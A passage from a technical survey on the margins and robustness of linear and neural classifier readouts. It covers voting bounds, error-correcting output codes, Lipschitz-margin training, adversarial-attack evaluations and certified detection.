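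*Liquid State Machine with Dendritically Enhanced Readout for Low-power, Neuromorphic VLSI Implementations* reports that 60 voting units trained with the p-delta rule could not match the accuracy of a readout with binary weights, despite using 60 times as many connections. Fernández-Delgado, Ribeiro and colleagues (2010), in *A Parallel Perceptron network for classification with direct calculation of the weights*, replaced the p-delta rule's repeated corrections with a formula that gives the weights in one step and optimises training error and the units' margins together. They found it competitive with both the p-delta rule and support vector machines, and its settings had little influence on the results.

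### Two kinds of generalisation bound

There are also proven limits on a group's error rate on new inputs. Some depend on how far inputs are from each unit's boundary, and others depend on the size of the lead in the vote.

Anthony (2003), in *On Boolean combinations of definitive classifiers*, studied groups that combine their units' outputs by any fixed logical rule, such as a majority vote. He derived bounds from the margins of the individual units, partly to give the p-delta rule a theoretical basis. A journal version, *On the generalization error of fixed combinations of classifiers*, appeared in 2007. According to Auer and colleagues, the bound falls as the units' margins grow, scales with the squares of those margins, and does not depend on the number of inputs.

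The counting argument for a single unit shows why such a bound is possible. If every unit is at least γ from its boundary on a training example, we can round each unit's weights slightly without changing any of the votes. The logarithm of the number of rounded groups is the number of units times the logarithm for one unit, so the part of the bound that accounts for choosing the weights is roughly three times as large for three units as for one. The argument holds even if a unit votes for the wrong side, as long as rounding does not change its vote. The p-delta rule's treatment of dissenting units is therefore useful here, even though it does not make a yes-or-no vote harder to reverse.

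The bounds based on the lead began with Schapire and colleagues in 1998. The latest comes from Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*. Suppose that training picks its voters from a finite set of H possible units and may give them unequal weights in the vote. Let v be a lead between 0 and 1, and L the share of the n training examples with a lead of v or less. For some constant c, with probability at least 1 − δ, every vote and every v above √(e ln H/n) satisfy

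error rate ≤ L + c [ √( L · ( ln(e/L) ln H/(v²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ) ) + ln(v²n/ln H) ln H/(v²n) + ln(e/δ)/n ].

This has the same form as their bound for a single unit, with v in place of γ and an extra factor of ln H. The proof replaces the full vote with a small random sample of voters. If the lead is large, a small sample nearly always gives the same result as the full vote, and there are few possible small samples to count. The original proof by Schapire and colleagues uses a sample of about ln n/v² voters. Larsen and Schalburg tighten the resulting bound with the same kind of cancellation they used for a single unit. Their bound matches a known lower limit up to a constant, except for extremely large training sets.

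Suppose each unit has ten inputs and a bias, and each of its eleven weights is an 8-bit number. Then H is 2⁸⁸ and ln H is about 61. With 10,000 training examples, the term for choosing the weights is about 0.16 if the lead is above 1/3 on all of them, and about 0.03 if the lead is close to 1. Both figures must still be multiplied by the unknown constant. If the weights are unrestricted, H is infinite, but Larsen and Schalburg cite a similar bound that replaces ln H with the VC dimension, a measure of flexibility. For a threshold unit with a bias, the VC dimension is the number of inputs plus one.

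The bound based on the lead does not depend on the number of voters, so three units and a thousand units get the same bound if their leads are the same. In the counting argument for the units' margins, the bound increases with every added unit. The number of inputs enters the bound based on the lead through ln H or the VC dimension, but it does not appear in Anthony's bound.

The two bounds can therefore rank the same groups of units in opposite orders. Anthony's bound favours three units that always split two to one but whose boundaries are far from the inputs, while the bound based on the lead favours three units that always agree but whose boundaries are close to the inputs.

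## Reading out several classes or a pattern of bits

A majority vote combines its units' outputs into a single sign, but many readouts use the outputs differently. A digit classifier may have ten units and output the digit whose unit has the largest decision value. Another group of units may produce a string of bits, such as a command, in which every bit matters. The amount of input change these readouts withstand depends on how they combine their units as well as on the input's distance to each unit's boundary.

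### The distance to a change of class

Suppose the unit for class i has weights w_i, bias b_i and decision value s_i, and the readout outputs the class with the largest value. If that class is c, a rival j overtakes it when s_c − s_j falls below zero. This difference is

s_c − s_j = (w_c − w_j)·x + (b_c − b_j),

which is the decision value of a single unit with weights w_c − w_j. The distance formula for one unit therefore gives the smallest change that lets j draw level. The class changes as soon as any rival overtakes, so

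distance to a change of class = the smallest value, over all rivals j, of (s_c − s_j) / D(w_c − w_j).

The class with the second-highest score is not always the one that needs the smallest input change to tie with the top class. If a class scores 0.05 below the top class and their weight vectors differ by a vector of length 0.5, a tie takes an input change of length 0.1. If another class scores 0.1 below the top class but the difference between their weight vectors has length 2, a change of only 0.05 is needed.

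The smallest input change that alters the class can be much smaller than the input's distance to even the nearest unit's boundary. Take three units without biases and with weights (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, −1). At the input (1, 0.25) their decision values are 1, 0.95 and −0.25. Each weight vector has length 1, so these values, ignoring sign, are the input's distances to the three boundaries. The input is therefore at least 0.25 from every boundary, and at least 0.95 from those of the two leading units. But the first unit leads the second by only 0.05, and their weights differ by a vector of length 0.63, so a change of about 0.05 / 0.63 ≈ 0.08 is enough to change the class.

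The first unit's distance from zero can also understate how large a change the class can withstand. If the second and third units have a bias of −1 and the input is (0.01, 0), the first unit's value is 0.01. A slight change to the input can make it negative, but the other two values are close to −1, so the class stays the same for any change shorter than 0.71. Zero has no special role in this readout, because adding the same weights to all three units would shift every decision value without changing any lead.

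The individual margins give a lower limit on the distance to a change of class when all weight vectors have length 1, the correct unit's value is above γ and all the others are below −γ. The correct unit's value then exceeds every other by more than 2γ. The difference between two weight vectors has length at most 2, so the distance to a change of class is more than 2γ/2 = γ. It is close to γ only if another unit's weight vector points almost exactly opposite to the correct unit's. If the two vectors are at right angles, the input must move at least 1.41γ before that other unit's value matches the correct unit's.

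This condition is sufficient, but training often cannot meet it. Suppose a single input x takes the values −1, 0 and 1 for three different classes. No unit can be positive at 0 and negative at both −1 and 1, because its value at 0 is the average of its values at −1 and 1. A readout with the decision values −x − 0.5, 0 and x − 0.5 still classifies all three inputs correctly, even though the middle unit's value is always zero. Each input is 0.5 away from a change of class, the most any classifier could achieve.

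For a largest-value readout, training should therefore require the correct unit to lead its strongest rival by at least γ. If the lead is smaller, the rule adds ηx to the correct unit's weights and subtracts ηx from the rival's. As with a single unit, γ stands for a distance only while the weights stay bounded, and here the differences w_c − w_j are what must stay bounded.

Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, gives a more general guarantee, which also covers decision values that are not linear in the input. It uses the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which a change can grow between the input and the list of decision values. If both changes are measured in the p-norm, the class stays the same for any input change smaller than

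lead / (2^(1 − 1/p) · L).

The power of 2 comes from Hölder's inequality. The lead is the difference between two decision values, so in the Euclidean case a change of length t in the list of values can change the lead by at most √2·t. For the three units without biases, L is √2 and the guaranteed distance at (1, 0.25) is 0.025, about a third of the true distance. The guarantee is loose because L allows for the worst direction for all three units together, while the exact formula uses only the difference between two of them.

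With random noise, the number of rival classes matters too. If nine rivals each need an input change of 0.05 to tie with the winning class, and every input carries independent Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02, each rival has a 0.6% chance of scoring higher than the winner. The class then changes up to 5.6% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a single rival at the same distance.

### When every bit has to be right

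If the output is a pattern of bits and a single wrong bit spoils it, an adversary needs to flip only the unit whose boundary is nearest to the input. The pattern withstands any change smaller than the distance to that boundary. Adding units can reduce this distance but never increase it.

Under random noise, the chance of at least one flip grows with the number of units. At a distance of 2.5σ, one unit flips with probability 0.62%. If the units flip independently, the probability that none of k units flips is (1 − 0.0062)^k. For 100 units this is 54%, so the other 46% of patterns contain at least one flip. To keep that share below 1%, each unit's flip probability has to be about 0.01%, which requires a distance of 3.7σ.

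| Number of units | Patterns with a flip, all units at 2.5σ | Distance that keeps this below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 2.3σ |
| 10 | 6% | 3.1σ |
| 100 | 46% | 3.7σ |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 4.3σ |

The distance needed rises slowly with the number of units because the tail of the normal curve falls steeply. A margin that is ample for one unit can be far too small for a thousand, but increasing it by about 70% is enough to compensate. Every unit needs the larger margin, though. If 99 units are at 3.7σ and one is at 1σ, that one unit alone causes errors in 16% of the patterns.

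These figures assume that the units flip independently, which is seldom true when they share inputs. If every input has independent Gaussian noise of equal strength, the correlation between the shifts in two units' decision values equals the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. The flips are therefore independent only if the weight vectors are at right angles, and k vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other if there are fewer than k inputs.

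Correlation does not change the average number of flips, which stays at 0.62 per pattern for 100 units at 2.5σ, but it changes how the flips are distributed across patterns. Multiplying each weight vector by its unit's correct output gives a vector such that a shift against it pushes the unit towards a flip. If every pair of these vectors has a cosine of 0.5, only 17% of patterns contain a flip, but those patterns contain 3.6 on average, compared with 1.3 when the flips are independent. If all the vectors are identical, all 100 bits flip together in 0.62% of patterns, and the other patterns contain no flips.

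When every bit in a pattern must be correct, clustering of the flips helps, because the same number of flips spoils fewer patterns. Clustering hurts once the readout can correct a few flips.

### Codewords that correct flips

In 1991, Dietterich and Bakiri proposed giving each class a string of bits, called its codeword, and training one binary classifier for each bit. This scheme is called an error-correcting output code. The readout compares the classifiers' output string with every codeword and chooses the class whose codeword differs from it in the fewest bits, which is the smallest Hamming distance.

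Suppose any two codewords differ in at least d bits. After t flips, the output differs from the correct codeword in t bits and from every other codeword in at least d − t. The correct codeword is still the nearest if t is smaller than d − t. The code therefore corrects up to (d − 1)/2 wrong bits, rounded down (Philippon and Gagné, 2023, *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*).

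*Contrastive ECOC* (Chou and Chen, 2025) illustrates this with four classes and ten bits. The codeword of class 4 is 1011011001, and the classifiers output 1011010111, which differs from it in three bits. The next nearest codeword differs from the output in four, so the readout correctly chooses class 4. The two closest codewords in this code are five bits apart, which guarantees the correction of only two flips, and the readout corrects three here because of which bits flipped.

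If each class has its own unit, which should output +1 for that class and −1 for all others, any two codewords differ in two bits and the code cannot correct any errors. Longer codes can correct some errors, up to a limit. Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, use Plotkin's bound, a theorem of coding theory by which at least two of any M codewords of N bits differ in at most (N/2)·M/(M − 1) bits. With many classes, that is about half the bits, so no code is guaranteed to correct more than about a quarter of them. For ten classes and 16 bits, the smallest distance between codewords can be at most 8, which is enough to correct three flipped bits.

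Correcting up to three flips greatly reduces errors when the flips are independent. With 16 units at 2.5σ, 9.5% of patterns contain at least one flip, but fewer than three in a million contain the four or more that can cause an error. If the weight vectors, multiplied by the correct bits, have a pairwise cosine of 0.5, the probability of four or more flips rises to 0.44%. A single unit flips 0.62% of the time, so at that correlation the code has lost nearly all its advantage over one unit.

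Kumoi, Yagi and Kobayashi (2026), in *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*, analyse classifiers that estimate each bit's probability with Gaussian noise in the log-odds. They measure how far the error rate exceeds that of the best possible classifier. A large Hamming distance between codewords is necessary and sufficient for reducing this excess. If the codewords of the two most probable classes stay close together, the excess cannot fall below a fixed amount, however long the code is. In their tests on image features, the excess fell as this distance grew, but with many classes it levelled off at a moderate distance.

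### One change, many flips

An adversary can push several bits towards a flip together, without relying on independent flips to coincide. Suppose the linear units correctly classify an input a of class c and an input a′ of class j. Each of the d units whose bits differ between the two codewords is then positive on one of these inputs and negative on the other. Training the bits to be correct therefore also creates a shared direction of attack, because moving from a towards a′ pushes the decision values of all d units towards a flip at once.

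How much this costs depends on the angles between the weights. Choosing the codeword with the smallest Hamming distance discards the size of the decision values. Many readouts keep it by choosing the codeword closest to the list of decision values in Euclidean distance. As *HiER-BLS* (2026) points out, this is the same as multiplying the decision values by the bits of each codeword, coded as +1 and −1, and picking the class with the largest total. The result is a largest-value readout, so the distance formula applies to it. Suppose two codewords differ in d bits, and the input is at distance γ on the correct side of each of those d boundaries. If the weight vectors have length 1 and a cosine of q with one another after multiplication by the correct bits, the wrong codeword draws level at the same distance as for d flips in a majority vote,

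γ√(d / (1 + (d − 1)q)).

For d = 8 this is 2.83γ if the weight vectors are at right angles, 1.33γ if q is 0.5, and γ if they coincide.

Even when the weight vectors are at right angles, with γ = 2.5σ and d = 8, a deliberately chosen input change of length 7.1σ is enough to make the wrong codeword tie with the correct one. As with a single unit, harmless noise is typically longer, at 10σ on 100 inputs.

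Verma and Swami argued that codes would also resist adversaries, because codewords that are further apart require a larger change in the outputs and therefore in the inputs. The step from outputs to inputs assumes that the outputs respond about equally strongly to input changes whichever code is used. Verma and Swami observed this on several data sets, but it need not hold for linear units. N identical units of length 1 respond √N times as strongly as one, and the Euclidean distance between codewords also grows like √N, so the two effects cancel. The argument works only if the units respond to different features of the input. Verma and Swami recognised that correlated errors reduce the effective distance between codewords, and split the bits among four separate networks.

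They reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, when an adversary could change each pixel value by about 3% of its range. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined this defence and twelve others and found that none was as robust as its original evaluation suggested. The output code's accuracy fell below 5% under changes of the same size. Numerical problems in the output stage had kept the original search from finding harmful changes. This cannot happen with a linear readout, because the formula gives the distance without a search.

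Philippon and Gagné then tested how much the networks' independence matters. They trained 16-bit codes with d = 8 on the same photographs and varied how many bits shared most of their layers.

| Bits per shared network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under the strongest per-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88.5% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 7.1% |
| 1 (no sharing) | 85.8% | 26.4% |

With four bits per network, the attacks most often flipped eight bits, the full distance to another codeword, although four would have been enough. With separate networks, the attacks seldom flipped many more than the minimum. Some of the gain may come from the larger total size of the 16 separate networks, but ordinary ensembles of 6 and 16 full networks had almost no accuracy left under attack.

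Longer codes did not help. With separate networks, a 64-bit code that could correct 15 flips kept 23.6% accuracy under the strongest per-pixel attack, slightly less than the 16-bit code that could correct three. Philippon and Gagné attribute this to the longer codes having more bits that divide the classes in similar ways, so the classifiers for those bits make similar mistakes.

Training each bit's network on its own worst-case perturbations raised accuracy under one strong attack from 26.4% to 41.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell to 80.7%. Training on perturbations aimed at the whole code reached only 34.2% under that attack. An attack on the whole code has to flip only four bits, so the networks for the other bits train on changes not aimed at them. It therefore makes sense to enforce robustness on each bit of an output code separately, even though the readout can tolerate some wrong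 bits.

Chou and Chen learn the codewords from the training data, with penalties that push codewords apart and make the bits less alike. On CIFAR-10, their three variants kept between 2.4% and 14.5% accuracy under the stronger of two standard attacks, compared with zero for an ordinary network. Standard attacks had made the 2019 code look more robust than it was, so these figures may also be too high.

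### Random bit changes in any combination of units

When the inputs are +1 or −1, the unit's noise sensitivity is also limited for any weights, even without a margin. Noise sensitivity is the probability that the output changes when each bit of a uniformly random input is flipped independently with probability ε.

For a single unit, Peres proved that this probability is at most a constant times √ε. *Learning Intersections and Thresholds of Halfspaces* (Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio, 2002) gives 8.54 as a possible constant. The square root arises because the changed bits shift the decision value by an amount proportional to √ε, and the share of inputs that close to the boundary is proportional to the shift. The bound is loose with this constant. If 1% of bits change, the bound is 85%, but a unit with many equal weights and no bias changes its output on only 6.4% of inputs.

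Reducing ε a hundredfold, to 0.01%, reduces the share of outputs that flip only tenfold, to 0.64%. The remaining flips come from inputs near the boundary. If an input's decision value is one standard deviation from zero, which is the margin κ = 1 in Gardner's calculation, changing 1% of the bits flips the output less than once in a million times.

Klivans and colleagues extend the limit to any yes-or-no function of k units, such as a majority vote or a code that distinguishes two classes. The final output can change only if at least one unit flips, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the k flip probabilities. The noise sensitivity is therefore at most a constant times k√ε.

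Some rules are much less sensitive. An intersection outputs +1 only if all its units do, as when a reading must satisfy several limits at once. Harsha, Klivans and Meka (2009), in *An Invariance Principle for Polytopes*, conjectured that its sensitivity grows only like √(ε ln k), and Kane (2013), in *The Average Sensitivity of an Intersection of Half Spaces*, proved it. When the number of units rises from 10 to 1,000, the general bound grows by a factor of 100 and Kane's by a factor of 1.7.

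Kane's proof adds the units one at a time and tracks the average sensitivity, which is the expected number of bits that would change the output if flipped alone. If a new unit turns a share p of the inputs from +1 to −1, it raises the average sensitivity by at most a constant times p√(n ln(1/p)), where n is the number of bits. The shares add up to at most 1, so the sum of these bounds is largest when each of the k units accounts for about 1/k of the inputs, which gives a constant times √(n ln k). Dividing the bits into about 1/ε random groups and flipping one whole group at a time converts this into the limit on noise sensitivity. Kane also shows that some intersections reach the limit on average sensitivity, up to a constant.

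The sensitivity of rules between an intersection and a majority vote lies between these two rates. In *Fooling Thresholds of Halfspaces*, Qin, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider groups of m units that output +1 if at least r of them do, with r at most m/2. They prove that the sensitivity is at most proportional to r√(ε ln(m/r)), and that for some such groups it grows in proportion to r. For a majority vote, r is about half of m, so the sensitivity can grow in proportion to m, and the general limit has the right order in the worst case.

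A majority vote can be this sensitive if its units have parallel boundaries and the side with output +1 alternates from one unit to the next. As an input crosses these boundaries, it gains a vote for +1 at the first, loses one at the second, and so on. With an odd number of units, the majority changes at every crossing. The vote then has as many boundaries as units, and correspondingly more inputs lie close to one of them. If the units read separate inputs, their boundaries cannot be parallel, and Klivans and colleagues prove that the sensitivity of a majority vote then grows only with a power of ln k.

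## Readouts that sit on top of other layers

The distance formula gives the distance to a readout's boundary in the space of features it reads, but disturbances usually enter earlier, at the network's input.

### From feature distance to input distance

Write h(x) for the features that the earlier layers compute from the input x. The Lipschitz constant L of these layers limits how far they can stretch a change: ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖ for every x and δ. If the features lie at distance m from the readout's boundary, a flip takes a feature change of at least m. The input change must then be at least

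m / L.

If the layers below the readout have Lipschitz constant L = 10, a feature distance of 0.05 guarantees an input distance of only 0.005. For readouts that choose the class with the largest value, m is the feature distance to a change of class (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018, *Lipschitz-Margin Training*).

An input's true distance from the decision boundary can be much larger than m/L. Suppose the two training examples are (0.05, 0.4) with label +1 and (−0.05, −0.4) with label −1. The earlier layers multiply the first coordinate by 10 and leave the second unchanged, so L is 10 and the features are (0.5, 0.4) and (−0.5, −0.4). The table compares two readouts that have no bias.

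| Readout weights | Feature distance m | m/L | True input distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.78, 0.62), the widest feature margin | 0.64 | 0.064 | 0.082 |
| (0, 1), second feature only | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.40 |

Training the readout for the widest margin produces the first set of weights, which withstands only a fifth as much input change as the second set. The guarantee m/L ranks the two sets in the wrong order because it applies a tenfold stretch to every feature change, including changes in the second feature.

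In this example the earlier layers are linear, so we can multiply them into the readout and apply the distance formula to the resulting single unit. Nonlinear layers have no fixed combined weights, which makes the exact distance hard to find. When noise arises in the features themselves, as in an analog readout, no earlier layer stretches it, so the full distance m applies.

### How training can stretch the features

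A larger m raises the guarantee when the earlier layers are frozen, because L is then fixed. If the earlier layers are trained together with the readout, they can raise m without any benefit. For example, multiplying all features by 10 raises m from 0.05 to 0.5 but also raises L from 10 to 100, so the guarantee m/L stays at 0.005. The true input distance does not change either. Scaling up a single unit's weights had the same effect, but here keeping the readout's weights at length 1 does not prevent it.

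This kind of growth lowers the logistic loss, just as a longer weight vector does in a single unit. Luo also derives a result on unbounded growth of the Lipschitz bound as training nears convergence.

Limiting the weights of the earlier layers may not help if the network uses batch normalisation. This operation divides each feature by its standard deviation over the training data and multiplies it by a trained factor. If a limit on the weights makes a feature ten times smaller, its standard deviation shrinks equally, and the division restores the feature's original size. A bound on L therefore has to include the normalisation.

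### Bounding the stretch during training

Lipschitz-margin training, the method of Tsuzuku and colleagues, makes the required lead grow with L. For each batch, the program computes an upper bound on L for the whole network. It then adds √2·cL to the decision value of every wrong class before calculating the loss, where c is the length of the input change to withstand. The loss is low only if the correct class leads by clearly more than √2·cL, so stretching the features raises both the lead and the requirement. The required margin in the worst-case loss of a single unit grew with the weights in the same way.

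The program bounds L for the whole network by combining the values for its layers. For a linear layer, L is the largest factor by which the layer stretches any vector, and the program estimates it by applying the layer repeatedly to a trial vector. It then multiplies the factors of successive layers and adds those of parallel branches whose outputs are summed. This takes about as much computation as one extra example per batch. If c is too large, the network can do no better than give every input the same output.

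On a small convolutional network, Lipschitz-margin training raised the median guaranteed distance from 0.012 to 1.02. The new median is larger than 0.97, the median length of the changes that an attack used to fool the same network after ordinary training.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also trained a 16-layer network to read house numbers from photographs. The table gives its accuracy, in per cent, under attacks that change the input by different Euclidean distances.

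| Training method | No attack | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.3 | 72.4 | 21.0 | 2.0 |
| Parseval network | 98.3 | 71.4 | 17.9 | 0.9 |
| Spectral norm regularisation | 98.3 | 73.7 | 20.4 | 1.4 |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.4 | 86.9 | 55.1 | 17.7 |

Parseval networks and spectral norm regularisation also limit how much each layer can stretch its input, but they did no better than weight decay. Tsuzuku and colleagues say this is partly because batch normalisation cancelled the limits and partly because neither method enlarges the margin.

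The guarantees for this larger network were weak. Just over half of the test images had a guaranteed distance above 0.029, but the attack failed on 55% of images with changes of 0.5. The attack ran only once per image, so a more thorough one might have succeeded more often. The true distance for each of these images lies between its guarantee and the smallest successful change that any attack could find.

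### Why bounds on L are loose

Multiplying the layers' factors assumes that each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. The product of their factors is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true L is 1. Small overestimates also compound with depth. If each of 16 layers inflates the bound by 26%, the final bound is about 40 times too large.

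The bound is also loose because L is set by the steepest place anywhere in the input space, while a particular input may lie in a much flatter region. Even in that region, the direction of steepest change may not lead to the boundary.

Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much each step loosens the guarantee in their small network. With ordinary training, the bound on L was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. That slope was 1.1 times the steepest one near each image, and the smallest successful change was 1.8 times the distance calculated from this local slope. Together, these factors make the guarantee about 80 times too small. After Lipschitz-margin training, the three factors were 1.4, 1.02 and 1.15, so training against the bound also made it much tighter.

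Calculating L exactly takes too long for all but small networks. Measuring slopes at many points is quick, but the steepest point may not be among them, so this gives only an estimate of L, without a guarantee.

### Penalising small input distances

Another approach, without using L, adds a penalty to the loss for each example whose estimated input distance is too small. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues estimated this distance as the lead of the correct class divided by the dual norm of the lead's gradient with respect to the input. This is the distance formula for a single unit, with the gradient in place of the weights. Stretching the features multiplies the lead and the gradient by the same factor, so the estimate stays the same.

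The estimate is exact only if the network is linear between the input and the boundary. If the network is flat around its training examples but steep a little further out, the gradient at those examples is small and the estimated distance is too large. To save computation, Elsayed and colleagues also treated the gradient as a constant when updating the weights. Each update therefore accounts only for its effect on the lead, which it can raise by stretching the features.

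DyART, a more elaborate method from 2023, searches step by step for the boundary point nearest each input and calculates how the distance to that point depends on the weights. It starts with ordinary training, then applies a penalty that rises exponentially as the distance shrinks.

Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, tested which of these additions matter. They trained VGG-16, a standard 16-layer image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs and attacked it by changing each pixel value by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. They used two attacks: APGD-CE, which follows the gradient of the loss, and AutoAttack, which combines APGD-CE with three others, including one that uses no gradients. For each method, the table gives the percentage accuracy of the version that did best against APGD-CE.

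| Training method | No attack | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty on the estimated distance | 87.4 | 14.3 | 0 |
| Same, after a period of ordinary training | 86.4 | 27.6 | 0 |
| Same, with an exponential penalty as well | 83.6 | 49.3 | 0.1 |
| Penalty on the distance found by search | 85.2 | 5.4 | 0 |
| DyART | 72.8 | 33.5 | 33.2 |

The fall from 49.3% to 0.1% suggests that the simpler methods made the gradient harder to follow without moving the boundary away from the images. Choosing versions by their accuracy against APGD-CE may have made this worse, because it favours networks on which that attack fails.

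Brooks and colleagues conclude that the period of ordinary training and the exponential penalty both improve robustness, but only the APGD-CE results support this. They suspect that DyART succeeds because it correctly calculates how the distance depends on the weights. That is plausible, but no run changed only that calculation. DyART also lost the most accuracy on clean images, 16 percentage points.

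### Adversarial training of the whole network

Adversarial training also measures the disturbance at the input. In a network, the program usually searches for the worst input change with several gradient steps, then updates all the layers on the changed example. Scaling up the features doesn't help, because it also scales up the effect of the disturbance.

The search can miss the worst input change, which the formula for a single unit gives exactly. The network may then learn to resist only the kind of change the search finds. Each search step takes about as much computation as an ordinary forward and backward pass through the network.

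Adversarial training provides no guarantee of its own, and m/L may not show how much it has increased resistance. In an adversarially trained version of the small network, Tsuzuku and colleagues found that the input changes that altered the classification were more than 2.4 times as long as the distance calculated from the local slope, compared with 1.8 times after ordinary training. The only evidence for resistance beyond the calculated distance is that attacks failed.

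### How slowly gradient descent widens the input distance

In some networks, ordinary gradient descent eventually finds the boundary with the largest input distance without any penalty. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) calculated how long this takes in a very small network. The network has one input x and two features, [w₁x + b₁]₊ and [w₂x + b₂]₊, where [·]₊ replaces negative values with zero. A fixed readout subtracts the second feature from the first. The training examples are x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1, so the best boundary is x = 0, at distance 1 from both.

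Once each feature responds to only one of the examples, the boundary lies at

(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

During training with an exponential loss, the numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows only like ln t, where t is the number of steps. The gap between the smallest input distance and the best possible one therefore shrinks like 1/ln t. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove this for almost all starting weights that give a loss below 0.5, if the step size is at most 0.5.

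The table shows one case, calculated from their update rules, with starting weights of 2.8 and −0.2, biases of zero and a step size of 0.1.

| Steps | Feature distance of x = 1 | Input distance of x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 0.80 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.1 | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 13.0 | 0.93 |

The boundary starts in the best position because both biases are zero. The unequal starting weights then push it away, and it returns very slowly. Between a thousand and a million steps, the feature distance more than doubles but the input distance grows by only an eighth, because most of the growth in feature distance is stretching.

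In 10,000 simulated runs with random starting weights, 2,368 learned to classify both examples. In about a tenth of these, the constant in the numerator had an absolute value of at least 1, so bringing the boundary within 0.01 of the best position would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps.

Smorodinsky and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that larger networks converge faster, but their proof covers only this network. The slow final approach may also matter little for many purposes, since the network in the table has 80% of the best distance after a thousand steps. More seriously, some networks approach the wrong boundary. Smorodinsky and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which an idealised form of gradient descent converges to weights with provably poor input distances, however long it runs. In the limit, training tends towards weights whose overall length, across all layers, is small relative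 to the decision values they produce, and such weights do not always put the boundary far from the inputs.

### Refusing inputs that lie too close to the boundary

A system can also refuse to classify an input that may have been altered. If a change of length ε or less has moved an input into another class, the altered input lies within ε of the boundary it crossed. The gap between its two highest class scores is then at most √2·Lε, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit to detect altered inputs. Refusing every input whose gap is at or below the limit catches all successful changes of length up to ε, regardless of the attack method.

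The detector also rejects unaltered inputs that lie near a boundary. On SortNet, a network designed so that L is 1, it rejected 10.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images for ε = 0.1, 31.5% for ε = 0.3, and 58.5% for ε = 0.5. It is almost useless for ε = 1, where it rejected 95%.

Zhang and colleagues call the numerical bounds on L for standard pretrained networks vacuous, and networks with attention layers may have no finite L unless the inputs are bounded. For such networks, Zhang and colleagues estimate L near each input. They search for a change of length up to ε that alters the input's class, then compare the leads at the original and changed inputs.

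In the simpler of the two detectors, this estimate cancels out. Let q be the lead of the predicted class at the input and q′ the lead of the same class at the second point, which is negative if another class has overtaken it. The estimated limit √2·L′ε equals q − q′, and the detector rejects the input if q + q′ ≤ q − q′, which simplifies to q′ ≤ 0. It therefore rejects an input exactly when its search finds a point where another class is level or ahead. The detector accepts an altered input if the search fails to find a way back across the boundary.

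The second detector also looks for a nearby point where the lead is largest. The table gives its results against standard attacks.

| Network and images | ε | Altered images refused | Clean images refused | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 100% | 29.9% | 75.0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 100% | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| VGG-16 after adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 99.6% | 32.2% | – |
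| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.5 | 99.3% | 32.8% | 80.4% |

The certified share, in the last column, is the proportion of altered images that the detector refused and for which the local estimate was large enough for the proof to apply. Checking this condition requires the original image, which the operator of a deployed system does not have. The certified share therefore describes the attacks in the test and cannot be used to guarantee a particular decision in use.

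The certified share also depends heavily on the attack. When Zhang and colleagues chose changes that gave the wrong class the largest possible lead, the certified share for VGG-16 at ε = 0.1 fell from 75% to 8.5%, although the detector still rejected every altered image. A more thorough search raised the share to 77.5%. On ImageNet, at most 0.9% of these attacks both changed the class and escaped the second detector. None of the attacks was designed to find places where the detector's search would fail, so these results may be too favourable.

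### Readouts of simulated neural circuits

The fixed circuit in a liquid state machine can also stretch differences between inputs. In *Real-Time Computing Without Stable States* (2002), Maass, Natschläger and Markram used the p-delta rule to train readouts for a recurrent circuit of 135 simulated spiking neurons. The input was one of five patterns, each made up of 40 half-second spike trains. Each of five groups of 50 readout neurons learned to recognise one pattern, even when every spike moved by a random amount with a standard deviation of 32 milliseconds.

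A recurrent circuit repeatedly transforms its own state, so even slight growth in the differences between states can build up. A difference that grows by 10% per step is about 14,000 times as large after 100 steps, and a readout margin then protects against only very small changes in the input. If the difference shrinks by 10% per step instead, less than a thirty-thousandth of it is left after 100 steps, and the readout can hardly distinguish one earlier input from another.

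Maass and colleagues measured how much the circuit stretches differences between inputs by feeding it pairs of different spike trains and comparing the resulting states. After the first 30 milliseconds, the distance between the states was roughly proportional to the distance between the inputs. Small shifts of the spikes in such a circuit move the state only a little, so a readout with a margin can still give the same output.

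With many more connections, the circuit became almost chaotic. Slightly shifted copies of one spike train, about 0.1 apart by the measure used, led to states as far apart as those of different patterns, which were 0.22 apart on average. The closest pair of states limits how large the margin can be, and these changes in state exceed that limit, so no margin can cover them in every direction.

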